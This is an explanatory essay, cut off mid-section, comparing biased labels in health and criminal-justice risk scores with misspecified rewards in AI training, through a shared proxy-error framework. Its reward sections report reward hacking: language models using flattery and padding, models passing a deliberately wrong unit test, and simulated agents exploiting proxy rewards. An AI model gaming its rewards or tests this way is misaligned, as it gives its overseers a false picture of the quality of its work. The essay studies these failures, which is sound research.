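# Proxy targets in unfair predictions and misspecified rewards: how far one statistical account covers both

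## What is a proxy target, and why compare these two failures?

A proxy target is a measured quantity that people use in place of the outcome they care about when they train a statistical model or an AI system. For example, a hospital that wants to predict who will fall ill can use records of what each patient's care cost, and a company that wants its chatbot to give good answers can use records of which answers people liked. Two research fields study what goes wrong with such substitutes. Algorithmic fairness researchers ask why some models treat one group of people worse than another. AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what their designers intend, ask why a system can score well and still behave badly.

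The standard fairness example comes from American health care. Health systems and insurers run programmes that give extra care to patients with chronic conditions, hoping to prevent emergencies. Places are scarce, so software ranks the patients. Researchers who examined one such ranking explain in Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* that the software was supposed to find people who were about to get sick, but it predicted who was about to run up high costs. Not everyone who needs care gets it, and patients who go without it cost little. Black patients therefore ranked below white patients who were no sicker.

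The alignment example is a language model, a program that produces text, trained to get high grades from a second program that evaluates its answers. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) lists flattery, padding and manipulated formatting among the tricks that still occur in the most advanced systems. When developers fix one, another tends to appear.

The two stories have the same outline, but that similarity is easy to overrate. Checking whether they have anything else in common requires some vocabulary.

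### Labels, scores, rewards and policies

To build a risk score, an analyst starts with past records. Each record holds known facts about a person (age, diagnoses, prescriptions) and one outcome to predict, called the training label. A learning procedure searches for a formula that turns the facts into guesses close to the labels, and the formula's output for a new person is that person's risk score. The procedure fits the labels regardless of what they mean, so if they record the following year's medical bills, the score predicts bills.

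In reinforcement learning, the system tries an action and receives a number, the reward, instead of being given the right answer. Training makes highly rewarded actions more frequent. A policy is the rule the system uses to choose actions. For a language model, the policy is in effect the model itself, which assigns a probability to each possible answer to a prompt. The hospital's rule, "offer a place to everyone in the top few per cent of scores", is also a policy.

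Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and paying people to grade every trial answer would cost too much. Developers therefore have people judge a sample of answers and train a reward model to predict those judgements. The reward model then grades the trial answers during training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists two other common sources of reward, verdicts from other AI systems and programs that check answers automatically.

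A reward model trained on human verdicts is much like a risk score, because it is a prediction formula whose training label is human approval. The two cases therefore share some statistical methods, which is one reason to take the comparison seriously.

### True target, proxy and proxy error

Write V for the true target, the outcome or quality people actually care about, which often goes unobserved. Write U for the proxy, the measured quantity that replaces it as a label or a reward. The proxy error is the difference:

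e = U − V, or equivalently U = V + e.

| | Care programme | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| True target, V | How ill the patient will be | How good the answer is |
| Proxy, U | The patient's medical spending | The reward model's score |
| Proxy error, e | Spending above or below what the illness would suggest | Score above or below what the answer deserves |
| Policy | Offer places to the highest-ranked patients | The model's rule for choosing an answer |

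The subtraction only makes sense on a common scale. To subtract chronic conditions from dollars, an analyst first has to convert one into the other, for instance by replacing each bill with the amount of illness that usually goes with a bill of that size. Rewards have no natural unit, so it often helps to compare rankings instead. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* defines a misspecified reward as a proxy that fails to preserve the order in which the true objective would rank the answers.

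How errors disturb a ranking follows from the definition by subtraction. For any two options a and b,

U(a) − U(b) = [V(a) − V(b)] + [e(a) − e(b)].

An error that is the same for every option cancels out. The proxy ranks the worse option first when the error for that option exceeds the error for the better one by more than the difference in their true values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that patient a has an illness of 6 and patient b an illness of 5. Patient b sees doctors easily and has bills that match the illness, so e = 0 and U = 5. Patient a lives far from a clinic and has bills that understate the illness by 2, so e = −2 and U = 4, and b gets the place. The same arithmetic applies if a and b are answers to a question, of quality 6 and 5, and human graders mark a down by 2 because it is blunt. The flattering answer, b, then gets the higher reward.

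All of this requires someone to say first what V is, which is a choice about aims. Chicago Booth's *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* makes this the first step of any audit, before anyone touches the data. An insurer setting next year's premiums may want to know only about spending, so spending is its true target and e is zero. Spending becomes a proxy when someone uses the same score to decide who gets care.

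### Three gaps that are easy to confuse

A model can go wrong at several points between what people care about and the action somebody takes. The *measurement gap* is between the true target and the proxy. The *learning gap* is between the proxy and what the trained model has learned of it. The *decision gap* is between a prediction and the right response to it.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2023) uses a baseball example to separate measurement from learning. The rulebook defines the strike zone as a rectangle, but the zone umpires actually call is a shorter, wider, irregular oval. A robot umpire that learns from recorded calls will learn the oval. With more recordings, it will get closer to the oval and may end up predicting umpires perfectly, with no learning gap left, but it will still be wrong about which pitches are strikes under the rulebook.

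In symbols, if S is the model's prediction, its total error splits into two parts:

S − V = (U − V) + (S − U).

The first bracket is the measurement gap and the second is the learning gap. An ordinary accuracy check compares predictions with held-back labels, so it measures only S − U. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) defines label bias as measurement error in the variable a model predicts. It cites research showing that if the error between the proxy label and the true one is not random, a model that performs well on the proxy is not guaranteed to be accurate on the true label. Its running example is recidivism, where the court cares about reoffending but the data record rearrest.

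The decision gap would remain even if both brackets were zero. A hospital that knew exactly how ill each patient would become would still have to work out whom the extra care would help, because the sickest patients may not benefit most. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) discusses part of this problem as "omitted payoffs", meaning that the person deciding cares about more than the predicted risk.

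The two fields might have the measurement gap in common. The reward side is more complicated because, for the language model, U is the output of another trained model, so the reward model's learning error becomes part of the language model's proxy error. If H stands for the human verdict, then e = (H − V) + (U − H). People may approve of the wrong answers (H − V), and the reward model may also mispredict what people approve of (U − H). *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) says a reward model is an imperfect proxy because its makers estimate it from a finite set of preferences. More human judgements would therefore shrink the U − H part of e for the language model, whereas more patient records would not change e for the hospital, because the label there is the bill itself.

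### Who has linked the two

The complaint is older than either field. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", an essay about organisations that reward one thing but want another. In the same year the economist Charles Goodhart wrote about monetary policy that a pattern in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *The Issue of Proxies and Choice Architectures* gives this alongside the wording most people now quote as Goodhart's law, which comes from Marilyn Strathern's later work on indicators of university quality: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

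Both wordings describe a measure that was good until someone used it as a target. This fits the language model fairly well but the hospital badly, since medical spending already understated the illness of people with poor access to care before anyone based a ranking on it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) note that the term has been used so broadly that its meaning may now be ambiguous, and they divide it into four mechanisms.

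Kerr's phrase reached fairness research through Mullainathan and Obermeyer's *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B* (2021), which replaces Kerr's managers, who reward A, with analysts who predict it. The paper treats mismeasured proxies as a separate mechanism of bias, harder to detect than the others in the literature. Two years later, Mullainathan and three coauthors applied the same idea in *The Inversion Problem* to recommender systems, which predict clicks as a proxy for preferences, and to software that imitates medical experts.

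The best single example connecting the two fields is that paper's audit of Facebook's news feed, which ranks friends' posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In the United States the feed ranked posts by friends of another race lower, and in India it did the same with posts by friends of another religion, even after the auditors allowed for the user's interest in the content. But when the auditors asked users in both countries what they would like to see, they valued posts from their own group and the other group about equally. Kleinberg and colleagues attribute much of the difference to automatic clicking. Facebook's tool for suggesting new friends, where people choose more deliberately, did not show the pattern, and time pressure seemed to increase bias in a laboratory version. The gap between what users click on and what they prefer on reflection therefore produces both an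 unequal outcome for a group, which concerns fairness researchers, and a system that fails to give its users what they want, which concerns alignment researchers.

Writing about the two failures has also begun to use similar language. Brookings compares algorithms to genies that grant a wish too literally, and calls bias a symptom of a deeper problem, that algorithms often do not do what they are supposed to do. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has used the genie in the lamp to describe AI systems that pursue an incomplete objective. *Advancing health equity in proactive health management* classifies the use of medical costs as a proxy for illness as "value misalignment". Shared language is weak evidence of a shared structure, but it does suggest that people in both fields have noticed a similarity.

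Formal proposals tend to be either too narrow to cover both cases or much broader. Guerdan and colleagues use "target variable bias" as an umbrella term for systematic differences between the outcome experts care about and its recorded substitute. Their diagram has an unobserved target, an observed proxy and a measurement model between them, which correspond to V, U and e here. But they restrict it to supervised models that help people decide, and explicitly exclude generative models and reinforcement learning, so it doesn't cover misspecified rewards.

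At the other extreme, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, propose "proxy failure" as one mechanism behind Goodhart's law and its many relatives. Whenever incentives or selection depend on an imperfect proxy, they argue, a pressure arises that tends to make the proxy worse. They open with Hanoi in 1902, where the colonial government paid for rat tails and residents began to breed rats. Their table of examples ranges from body counts in the Vietnam War to tampering with an AI system's reward, but it has no entry for a risk score trained on a biased label. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, adopts the term, mentions Goodhart, Kerr and reward hacking as related worries, and asks under what mathematical conditions maximising a proxy does harm.

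In a reply to their commentators, John and colleagues themselves raise the most serious obstacle to a single account. They separate *closed* proxy failure, in which optimisation makes the proxy worse, from *open* proxy failure, in which the proxy was poor for reasons unrelated to optimisation. The two can call for opposite advice, because relying more on the proxy may still help in an open case but will tend to aggravate a closed one. John and colleagues do not classify the two cases compared here, but the hospital's label looks open. The language model's reward looks like a mixture, since graders may like flattery from the start and training then makes it more common.

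A different objection is that the word "proxy" is applied too broadly. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) reserves it for labels of a different kind from the target, such as cost used in place of severity of illness. A hospital could record severity itself and still miss its target if it wants to know how severe the illness would have been under a different treatment, and choosing a better label cannot completely solve that problem. The paper warns that calling every imperfect measurement a proxy would obscure the problems and solutions specific to proxy variables. The warning is fair, and it applies even more to an account that also covers rewards.

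### What a common structure would have to deliver

None of these works proves that a biased risk score and a misspecified reward are the same failure. Writing U = V + e for both doesn't prove it either, because the equation is true by definition for any two numbers on the same scale. Stronger evidence would be a description of how e behaves that fits both cases.

The literature describes the error e in several ways. In Manheim and Garrabrant's simplest model, e is normally distributed random noise. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* defines the reward as αV + (1 − α)s, where α is between 0 and 1 and s is a spurious feature that people happened to reward. Subtracting V gives e = (1 − α)(s − V), which is not independent noise in general, because for a given s, e is lower for better answers. In the hospital, e depends on access to care and, through that access,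 on race. One equation would usefully describe both failures only if the same property of e caused both.

A single account of both failures should also provide a single test for them. For risk scores, Brookings recommends plotting the true target against the score separately for each group and checking whether the plots differ. The obvious counterpart for a language model is to plot the true quality of answers against their reward, separately for answers from before and after training, with the policy taking the place of the group. It is hard to establish whether this substitution is statistically valid, because the hospital's groups exist before the score does, while the new policy exists only because of the reward.

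The comparison also matters for choosing remedies. In the Brookings essay, changing the hospital's target from cost to health need almost doubled the number of Black patients selected. If the two failures are the same, a better reward should improve a language model's behavior as a better label improved the hospital's selection. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* gives some reason to doubt that this would be enough, because it describes models finding new ways to exploit their rewards after earlier ones were patched.

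## How does a biased label make predictions unfair?

A model that learns from a biased label copies the label's error into its predictions. If the error is larger for one group than for another, people with the same needs get different scores. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues measured this for the care-programme software described above in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (October 2019). They had the scores, the data that went into them, the label the software's makers had chosen and the patients' later medical records. Outside auditors rarely see all of these, because companies keep such software private.

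### A care programme that ranked patients by cost

The researchers studied primary care patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as white. The software gave each patient a score every year. A score above the 97th percentile automatically identified the patient for the programme, which offers dedicated nurses and extra appointments. The patient's doctor received a prompt to consider enrolment if the score was above the 55th percentile.

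The inputs came from the previous year's insurance claims: age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and detailed costs. The developers left out race. The label was total medical spending in the year ahead.

At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. Counting conditions ignores their severity, so the researchers also compared laboratory results and blood pressure. At the same score, Black patients had higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes and anaemia, worse kidney function and higher cholesterol. The researchers calculated that the difference in diabetes severity alone implies a 30% difference in death rates.

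The software made this mistake because Black patients cost an average of $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The difference was still $1,144 among people with the same specific illnesses. Black patients had less surgery and fewer specialist visits, but more emergency care and dialysis. Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport, work and childcare, and to how patients and doctors interact. They cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a white doctor and found that more of them took up preventive care when the doctor was Black.

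The proxy error e is lower for Black patients than for white patients at the same level of illness, V. An error that depends on group even when the true target is fixed is called differential error. Average spending did not reveal this error. Black patients cost more overall, $8,442 a year against $7,540, because they were sicker, with an average of 1.9 chronic conditions against 1.2.

The researchers ran a simulation to estimate how many places the bias affected. They compared a white patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it, and swapped them if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the patients on either side of the cut-off were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of identified patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

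### Why the score passed an audit on cost

A common fairness audit checks calibration within groups, meaning that people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to. For a score S and an outcome Y, the requirement is

E[Y | S = s, Black] = E[Y | S = s, white] for every score s,

where E stands for the average. The formula leaves the auditor to choose Y. The hospital's score came close to passing with cost as the outcome, and failed with illness.

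| Patients with similar scores | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score is miscalibrated on illness because it is calibrated on cost. Black and white patients with the same score cost about the same on average. But Black patients cost less than equally ill white patients, so at the same score, Black patients are sicker on average. The score could be calibrated on both outcomes only if the average proxy error at each score were the same in both groups.

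New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth Group, which sells the software as Impact Pro, to show that the algorithm did not discriminate or stop using it. The company's defence relied on the same audit. Government Technology quoted its statement that "the cost model within Impact Pro was highly predictive of cost", which was true but which nobody had disputed.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Optum, the UnitedHealth subsidiary that develops the software, repeated the analysis and got the same results. It called the conclusion "misleading" because hospitals were supposed to weigh the score alongside other information, above all the doctor's expertise. But doctors at the hospital in the study corrected little of the bias. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Random selection among patients with similar scores would have given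 18.3%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Selecting the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have given 26.9%.

### The same patients with a different label

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third how many chronic conditions would flare up in the year. They trained the models on two thirds of the data and tested them on the rest. For each model, the table shows what share of the patients with the top 3% of scores were Black, and how much of the hospital's total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness the whole top 3% accounted for.

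| Training label | Share of total cost | Share of avoidable cost | Share of chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The researchers describe the models' performance as notably similar across outcomes. That is reasonable for avoidable cost, where the total-cost and chronic-conditions models differ by half a percentage point, but it slightly overstates the similarity for the other two outcomes. The chronic-conditions model captured about 40% more of the illness than the total-cost model and about a quarter less of the spending. The Black share of the group changed much more than any of these figures, nearly doubling from one label to the other. An analyst who compared those two models on avoidable cost alone could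 have picked either without noticing how the choice affected Black patients.

Even the chronic-conditions label fell far short of the 46.5% in the simulation. The simulation swapped patients according to the illnesses they turned out to have, whereas a score has to predict those illnesses from the previous year's claims. So the 46.5% is better read as a measure of the disparity than as a forecast of what a new label would achieve.

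The manufacturer also tested a new label on its national data, which covered 3.7 million commercially insured patients. With the original cost label, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The manufacturer then replaced that label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, and kept the rest of the system, including the inputs and the training method, the same. The excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

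### Arrest as a proxy for offending

Courts use risk scores when deciding whom to release before trial, and parole boards use them when deciding whom to release on parole. The true target V is reoffending, but the data record rearrest, U. The size of the error is much harder to establish than in the hospital, where medical records provide a check, because most crimes that lead to no arrest are missing from the data.

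*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* (Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova, 2020) summarises the evidence on unequal policing. Unequal policing seems to play little part in arrests for violent crime. But surveys suggest that white people are at least as likely as Black people to use or sell drugs, while Black people are more than twice as likely to be arrested for it. Low-level offences make up most of the arrests in the data, so unequal policing could affect many labels.

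In the best-known dispute about these scores, both sides accepted rearrest as the label without question. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not later rearrested, the commercial risk score COMPAS had rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants. Critics replied that the score was calibrated across races. Researchers then showed that when groups have different rates of reoffending, a score generally can't both be calibrated and have equal error rates.

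Fogliato and colleagues ask how wrong that outcome would have to be to change the verdict. They consider "hidden" reoffenders, people who commit a new crime but aren't arrested for it, so that V = 1, U = 0 and e = −1. To keep the calculation simple, they assume no false arrests and complete records for Black defendants, so every hidden reoffender in the model is white. They call these assumptions implausible, and show in a supplement how to extend the results to incomplete records for Black defendants.

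COMPAS comfortably passed a standard statistical test of calibration on the recorded data. It would have failed if 20 white defendants at level 8 of the ten-level score had reoffended without being recorded. If at most about a tenth of the reoffenders at any level could go unrecorded, 30 unrecorded reoffenders would have been needed to make it fail.

These are worst cases, because the method places the hidden reoffenders where they do the most damage to the score's calibration. They show that the passed test was weak evidence, but they don't show whether COMPAS is miscalibrated. The researchers also found that COMPAS could fail a different test if hidden reoffenders made up 7% of white defendants, no matter which white defendants they were. The recorded gap in reoffending between Black and white defendants was 12 percentage points. If a little over half of that gap came from white defendants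 whom police did not catch, COMPAS would be biased against Black defendants even by the standard its defenders chose.

A biased label can also make a fair score look unfair. Using records from Pennsylvania, Fogliato and colleagues built a score that appeared to overestimate the risk of white offenders, who had fewer rearrests than Black offenders with the same score. But the score would have been calibrated on actual offending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and were distributed across score levels in the right way. An official who adjusted the score to match the arrest data might then have introduced a bias.

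The error e has opposite signs in the two cases. Spending understates the needs of Black patients, while arrests, if policing is unequal, understate the offending of white defendants relative to Black defendants. Both errors put Black people at a disadvantage, because a high score brings patients extra care but can lead to defendants being detained. So to tell whom a label harms, one needs to know both the sign of e and what the policy does with a high score.

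### How common biased labels are, and audits that avoid them

Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024), in *The Fragility of Fairness*, looked for the same problem in the datasets that researchers use to test fairness methods. They started from a published survey of benchmarks and kept the 14 that involved a concrete decision, in areas such as lending, criminal justice and university admissions. They judged that 69% had a proxy label that could be biased. This judgement is based on how each dataset came about and doesn't measure how large the errors are. They also looked for outcomes recorded for only some of the people and outcomes influenced by the organisation's own policies, and every dataset had at least one of the three problems.

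In their example of a proxy label, a company wants to hire good employees and trains a model on past performance reviews. Reviews are often harsher on some groups than their work deserves. If the company checks the model's fairness against reviews held back from training, the check inherits the same bias, and the model can pass even if it is unfair.

Fawkes and colleagues use causal sensitivity analysis to find how far off a fairness measure could be. The analyst draws a diagram of how group, true outcome, recorded outcome and prediction influence one another, sets a limit on how often the recorded outcome may be wrong, and computes the highest and lowest values of the fairness measure that fit the data. The range was often so wide that the original audit meant very little. Measures that depend heavily on the outcome were the least robust. One of these is predictive parity, which is related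 to calibration and requires that the model's flags be correct equally often in each group. Demographic parity, which requires only that the model select the same share of each group, was the most robust.

Demographic parity is robust to a biased label because it compares selection rates and never uses the outcome, but this means it also ignores need. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from lung cancer screening, where guidance recommends a scan for people with a risk above 2%. In their data, 74% of Black people and 62% of white people were above that threshold, but only about 35% of Asian and Hispanic people were. To screen every group at the white rate, doctors would have to scan Asian and Hispanic people with a risk as low as 1.2% and turn away Black people with a risk below about 2.6%. Some people would get scans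 likely to do them more harm than good, and others would miss scans they needed.

An auditor who suspects the label therefore can't solve the problem just by dropping it. The hospital study was convincing because the researchers could replace the label with a measurement much closer to illness. Coots and colleagues describe similar choices elsewhere in medicine. An early heart-risk score predicted coronary heart disease but left out heart failure, which is more common among Black people. For diabetes, they recommend against relying only on a past diagnosis, because people with little access to care may have the disease without knowing. A blood test is closer to the true target.

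### Label choice in health algorithms since 2019

The California Welfare and Institutions Code requires algorithms that assess members of Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance for people on low incomes, to reduce racial and other biases by considering "disease burden relative to utilization" and risk factors beyond cost and past use of care. The state now runs its own algorithm, which assigns every member a risk level each month, according to the California Department of Health Care Services' *RSST At A Glance*, a summary of a July 2025 document. According to the department's *About RSST*, the algorithm also looks for members who are not using services they probably need.

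California's algorithm responds to label bias in an unusual way, by treating unexpectedly low use of care as a warning, whereas the hospital's software treated low spending as a sign of good health. In the notation used here, it looks for people whose e is strongly negative. That requires an estimate of what they need, so the result still depends on how well the state measures need. Medi-Cal Connect, the data service that carries the algorithm, launched in 2024, and the California Health Care Foundation (2026) reports that health plans and care providers have been getting access in phases.

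Other health systems have audited their models more thoroughly without changing what they predict. In *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework*, Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) examined a model that UC Davis Health uses to find patients for care management. It predicts hospital stays and emergency visits over the next 12 months. Among 114,311 patients, the model underestimated hospital stays for Black, Hispanic and Asian American patients relative to white patients, and for people in the least healthy neighbourhoods relative to the healthiest.

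That finding is useful, but the audit compared predicted visits with actual visits. If some patients stay away from hospital when they should go, the visits they needed are missing from both counts. Gupta and colleagues explain that the hospital had chosen the outcome in advance because it needed to reduce unplanned visits. The label is close to the true target if the goal is fewer visits, but it's a proxy if the goal is better health, and this audit can't detect the proxy's error.

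In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) introduced AEquity, a metric designed to detect a bad label without first agreeing on a better measurement. They train a small network to compress and reconstruct patient data, then use its learning curve to estimate how much data it needs for each group. If a label puts Black and white patients in the same high-risk category but the two groups differ greatly on this metric, the label may be picking out different kinds of patient. With a sample of 1,024 patients, the metric differed clearly between the races when the label was total cost, but not significantly when it was chronic conditions.

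AEquity thus led to the same label that Obermeyer and colleagues chose, on a problem whose answer was already known. It would be harder to trust on a new problem, because a label that misses what matters for two groups can still make them look alike, and equally needy groups can differ for reasons unrelated to need.

### One hospital, and the assumption that the sickest benefit most

The most detailed figures in the 2019 study, including the $1,801 and the label experiments, come from a single hospital. The manufacturer's replication shows that the bias was not limited to that hospital, but it covered only people with commercial insurance. Neither dataset provides much evidence about people without insurance, for whom spending may be an even worse guide to illness. The count of chronic conditions is also a proxy, since a doctor usually has to diagnose a condition before it enters the records.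 If Black patients had more undiagnosed illness than White patients, the true disparity was larger than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8.

Another limit is the decision gap between predicting illness and knowing whom the programme would help. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems assume the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from extra care. The researchers make the same assumption when they count a place given to a healthier patient as a mistake.

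*Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization* (Sheth, Anders and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption in a working programme in Washington State for patients on Medicaid, the public insurance scheme for people with low incomes. Some clinics kept ranking patients by their risk of an emergency visit or hospital stay. Others switched to ranking them by how much the programme was likely to reduce that risk. The two methods agreed on only 20.4% of the patients in the top third. Ranking by benefit favoured people with newer illnesses and practical problems, such as an insurer refusing to pay for a medicine. Patients in the clinics that switched had 92.4 fewer visits per 1,000 months of membership than the 187.5 expected.

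An effect that large deserves some suspicion. The clinics were not assigned at random, and all but one of the researchers work for Waymark, the company that runs the programme. The figures are also hard to reconcile. About 31% of the patients took up the services, and the study estimates 208.4 fewer visits per 1,000 months among them. If the programme helped only those patients, the average over everyone would be about 64 fewer visits, not 92. The low overlap between the rankings is more reliable because it doesn't depend on comparing clinics, and it suggests that the decision gap can be large. But predicted benefit also depends on a label. Sheth and colleagues define benefit as a fall in emergency visits and hospital stays, so a patient whose health improves without any change in hospital use counts as not helped.

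## How does a misspecified reward make a system misbehave?

A misspecified reward makes bad behaviour more frequent. The system tries many answers, the reward gives some of them too high a score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A language model can produce new answers that score well, whereas the hospital's software could only rank the patients in its records.

### From human comparisons to a trained policy

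Training on human feedback starts from a language model that has learned from a large body of text and from example answers written by people. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these comparisons.

They then fit the reward model, which is usually another language model altered to output a single number. The fitting assumes that the difference between two scores determines which answer a person is likely to prefer:

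P(person prefers a to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[U(a) − U(b)])).

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an option that leads by 2 points has about an 88% chance. The procedure adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices as closely as possible.

After that the raters can go home, and the reward model grades the policy's new answers during training. Developers usually also penalise the policy for moving away from the reference policy, the one they started with. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give the policy that strikes the best balance between score and penalty:

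new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(kU),

where k is larger when the penalty is weaker. Substituting U = V + e splits the last factor into exp(kV) × exp(ke). A point of error therefore raises an answer's probability by as much as a point of quality does.

### Where the error comes from

Some of the error in a reward comes from the raters, who can only judge what they see. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Random errors would mostly average out over enough comparisons, but a mistake that most raters make will not. The online dialogue *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* discusses an argument by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, that people's errors are regular and predictable. If so, the reward model that best predicts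 the ratings will predict the errors too.

One participant in the dialogue asks why a reward that is slightly off in a predictable direction should be a disaster. The other replies that small errors everywhere would be tolerable, and that the danger is a reward that is wildly wrong about some answers. That may be right for the catastrophes they have in mind, but moderate errors can still cause unfairness. The hospital's label was off by a moderate amount for a large group of people, which changed who got a place because places were scarce.

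Reward models also learn to reward features that happened to go with good answers, and length is the usual example. Gao and colleagues saw trained models write very long answers where a short one would have been better, and they suggest two possible reasons. Longer answers may really be better within the range that raters saw, and the reward model extends the pattern too far. Or informative answers may tend to be long, and padding adds length without information. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* gives two more examples: answers that sound confident but are no more helpful, and the repetition of rare words that happen to score well. If raters are impressed by confidence, the error is in their verdicts (H − V). The repetition of rare words must be an error of the reward model (U − H), because no rater would approve of it.

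Gaps in the data are harder to notice. The comparisons mostly cover answers that the starting policy tends to give, so the reward model can be accurate on those and badly wrong about rare ones. Dandapanthula and colleagues show this with a simple model, illustrated here with invented numbers. Suppose one answer in a thousand is bad, and the reward model overrates bad answers so much that k times their score is 10 higher than k times the score of good answers. The formula above multiplies the odds of a bad answer by exp(10), about 22,000, so bad answers rise from 0.1% of answers to about 96%. A developer who had checked 500 typical answers beforehand would more likely than not have seen no bad ones.

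*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for a fixed amount of training, wrong scores for answers that the starting policy rarely gives have a negligible effect. The longer the training, the rarer those answers have to be. This result is compatible with the previous one, although it sounds like the opposite. Together they mean that a gap in the data can be harmless at first and become harmful as training continues. The paper also proves that some errors help. A policy can get stuck on a mediocre answer that it already gives often, and scoring that answer too low can move training past it.

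### When a program gives the reward

For mathematics and programming, developers can often use a program instead of raters to check answers. Shang and colleagues point out that the resulting rewards are often proxies too, although developers call them "verifiable rewards", which makes them sound like the true target. A unit test checks whether code gives the expected results on a few chosen inputs, so code that fails on other inputs can still pass, which makes e positive. A mathematics checker usually ignores the intermediate steps. It can also misread a correct final answer, which makes e negative.

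The test can also be wrong. In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) gave models a set of programming problems, each with one deliberately incorrect unit test, and told them they could decline to submit anything. Many models submitted code that passed every test, including the incorrect one.

An automatic check is more like the hospital's label than a reward model is. A test correctly records whether code passed it, just as the bill correctly recorded the cost of care, so running the same tests on more programs would not reduce the error.

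### Wrong weights, wrong concept, wrong scope

Some of the first systematic experiments used small agents in simulations, where the researchers could write down the true reward and measure what the proxy missed. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents in four simulations, covering highway traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing for diabetes and the Atari game Riverraid. They tested nine proxy rewards of three kinds. Some gave the right goals the wrong weights, some used the wrong concept for a goal, and some measured the right thing in only some of the places that matter.

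| What is wrong | Example from the traffic simulation | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | 4 | 1 |
| Concept | Average speed in place of commuting time | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | Speed measured only near a merge | 1 | 1 |

In the average-speed example, small networks learned to let a car merge from the on-ramp, which slowed the main road a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp. The many cars on the main road then kept their speed, so the average speed rose, but the average commute time also rose because the people on the ramp never reached their destinations.

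In four of the five cases where the true reward fell, it fell suddenly once the network passed a certain size, so the drop was hard to predict from smaller networks. Nine proxies are too few to say which kind is most dangerous. The number of harmful proxies also depends on what the researchers varied. A Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth flying is counted among the four harmless ones, but the true reward fell when they trained an agent on it for longer.

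Pan and colleagues found that the proxy and the true reward were positively correlated in most cases, often strongly, even for trained agents that were exploiting the proxy. Checking the correlation would therefore not have exposed most of these problems. Only the average-speed reward had a negative correlation.

Using medical spending as a proxy for illness would count as a wrong concept in this scheme. Using arrest records to measure offending is closer to wrong scope, since they capture offending only where the police notice it. The insulin simulation reverses the hospital's case, because the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true target was the cost of treatment to a patient with little money. Larger networks reduced the risk further but used more insulin, which made the treatment more expensive. Many people would say that the researchers had the proxy and the target the wrong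 way round, and the simulation could not settle whether they did.

### How far a reward model can be pushed

Gao and colleagues wanted to measure how the true quality of a language model's answers changes as training pushes the reward up. Asking people at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead of human raters and called its score the "gold" reward. The gold model picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, and the researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on those choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy while tracking the gold score.

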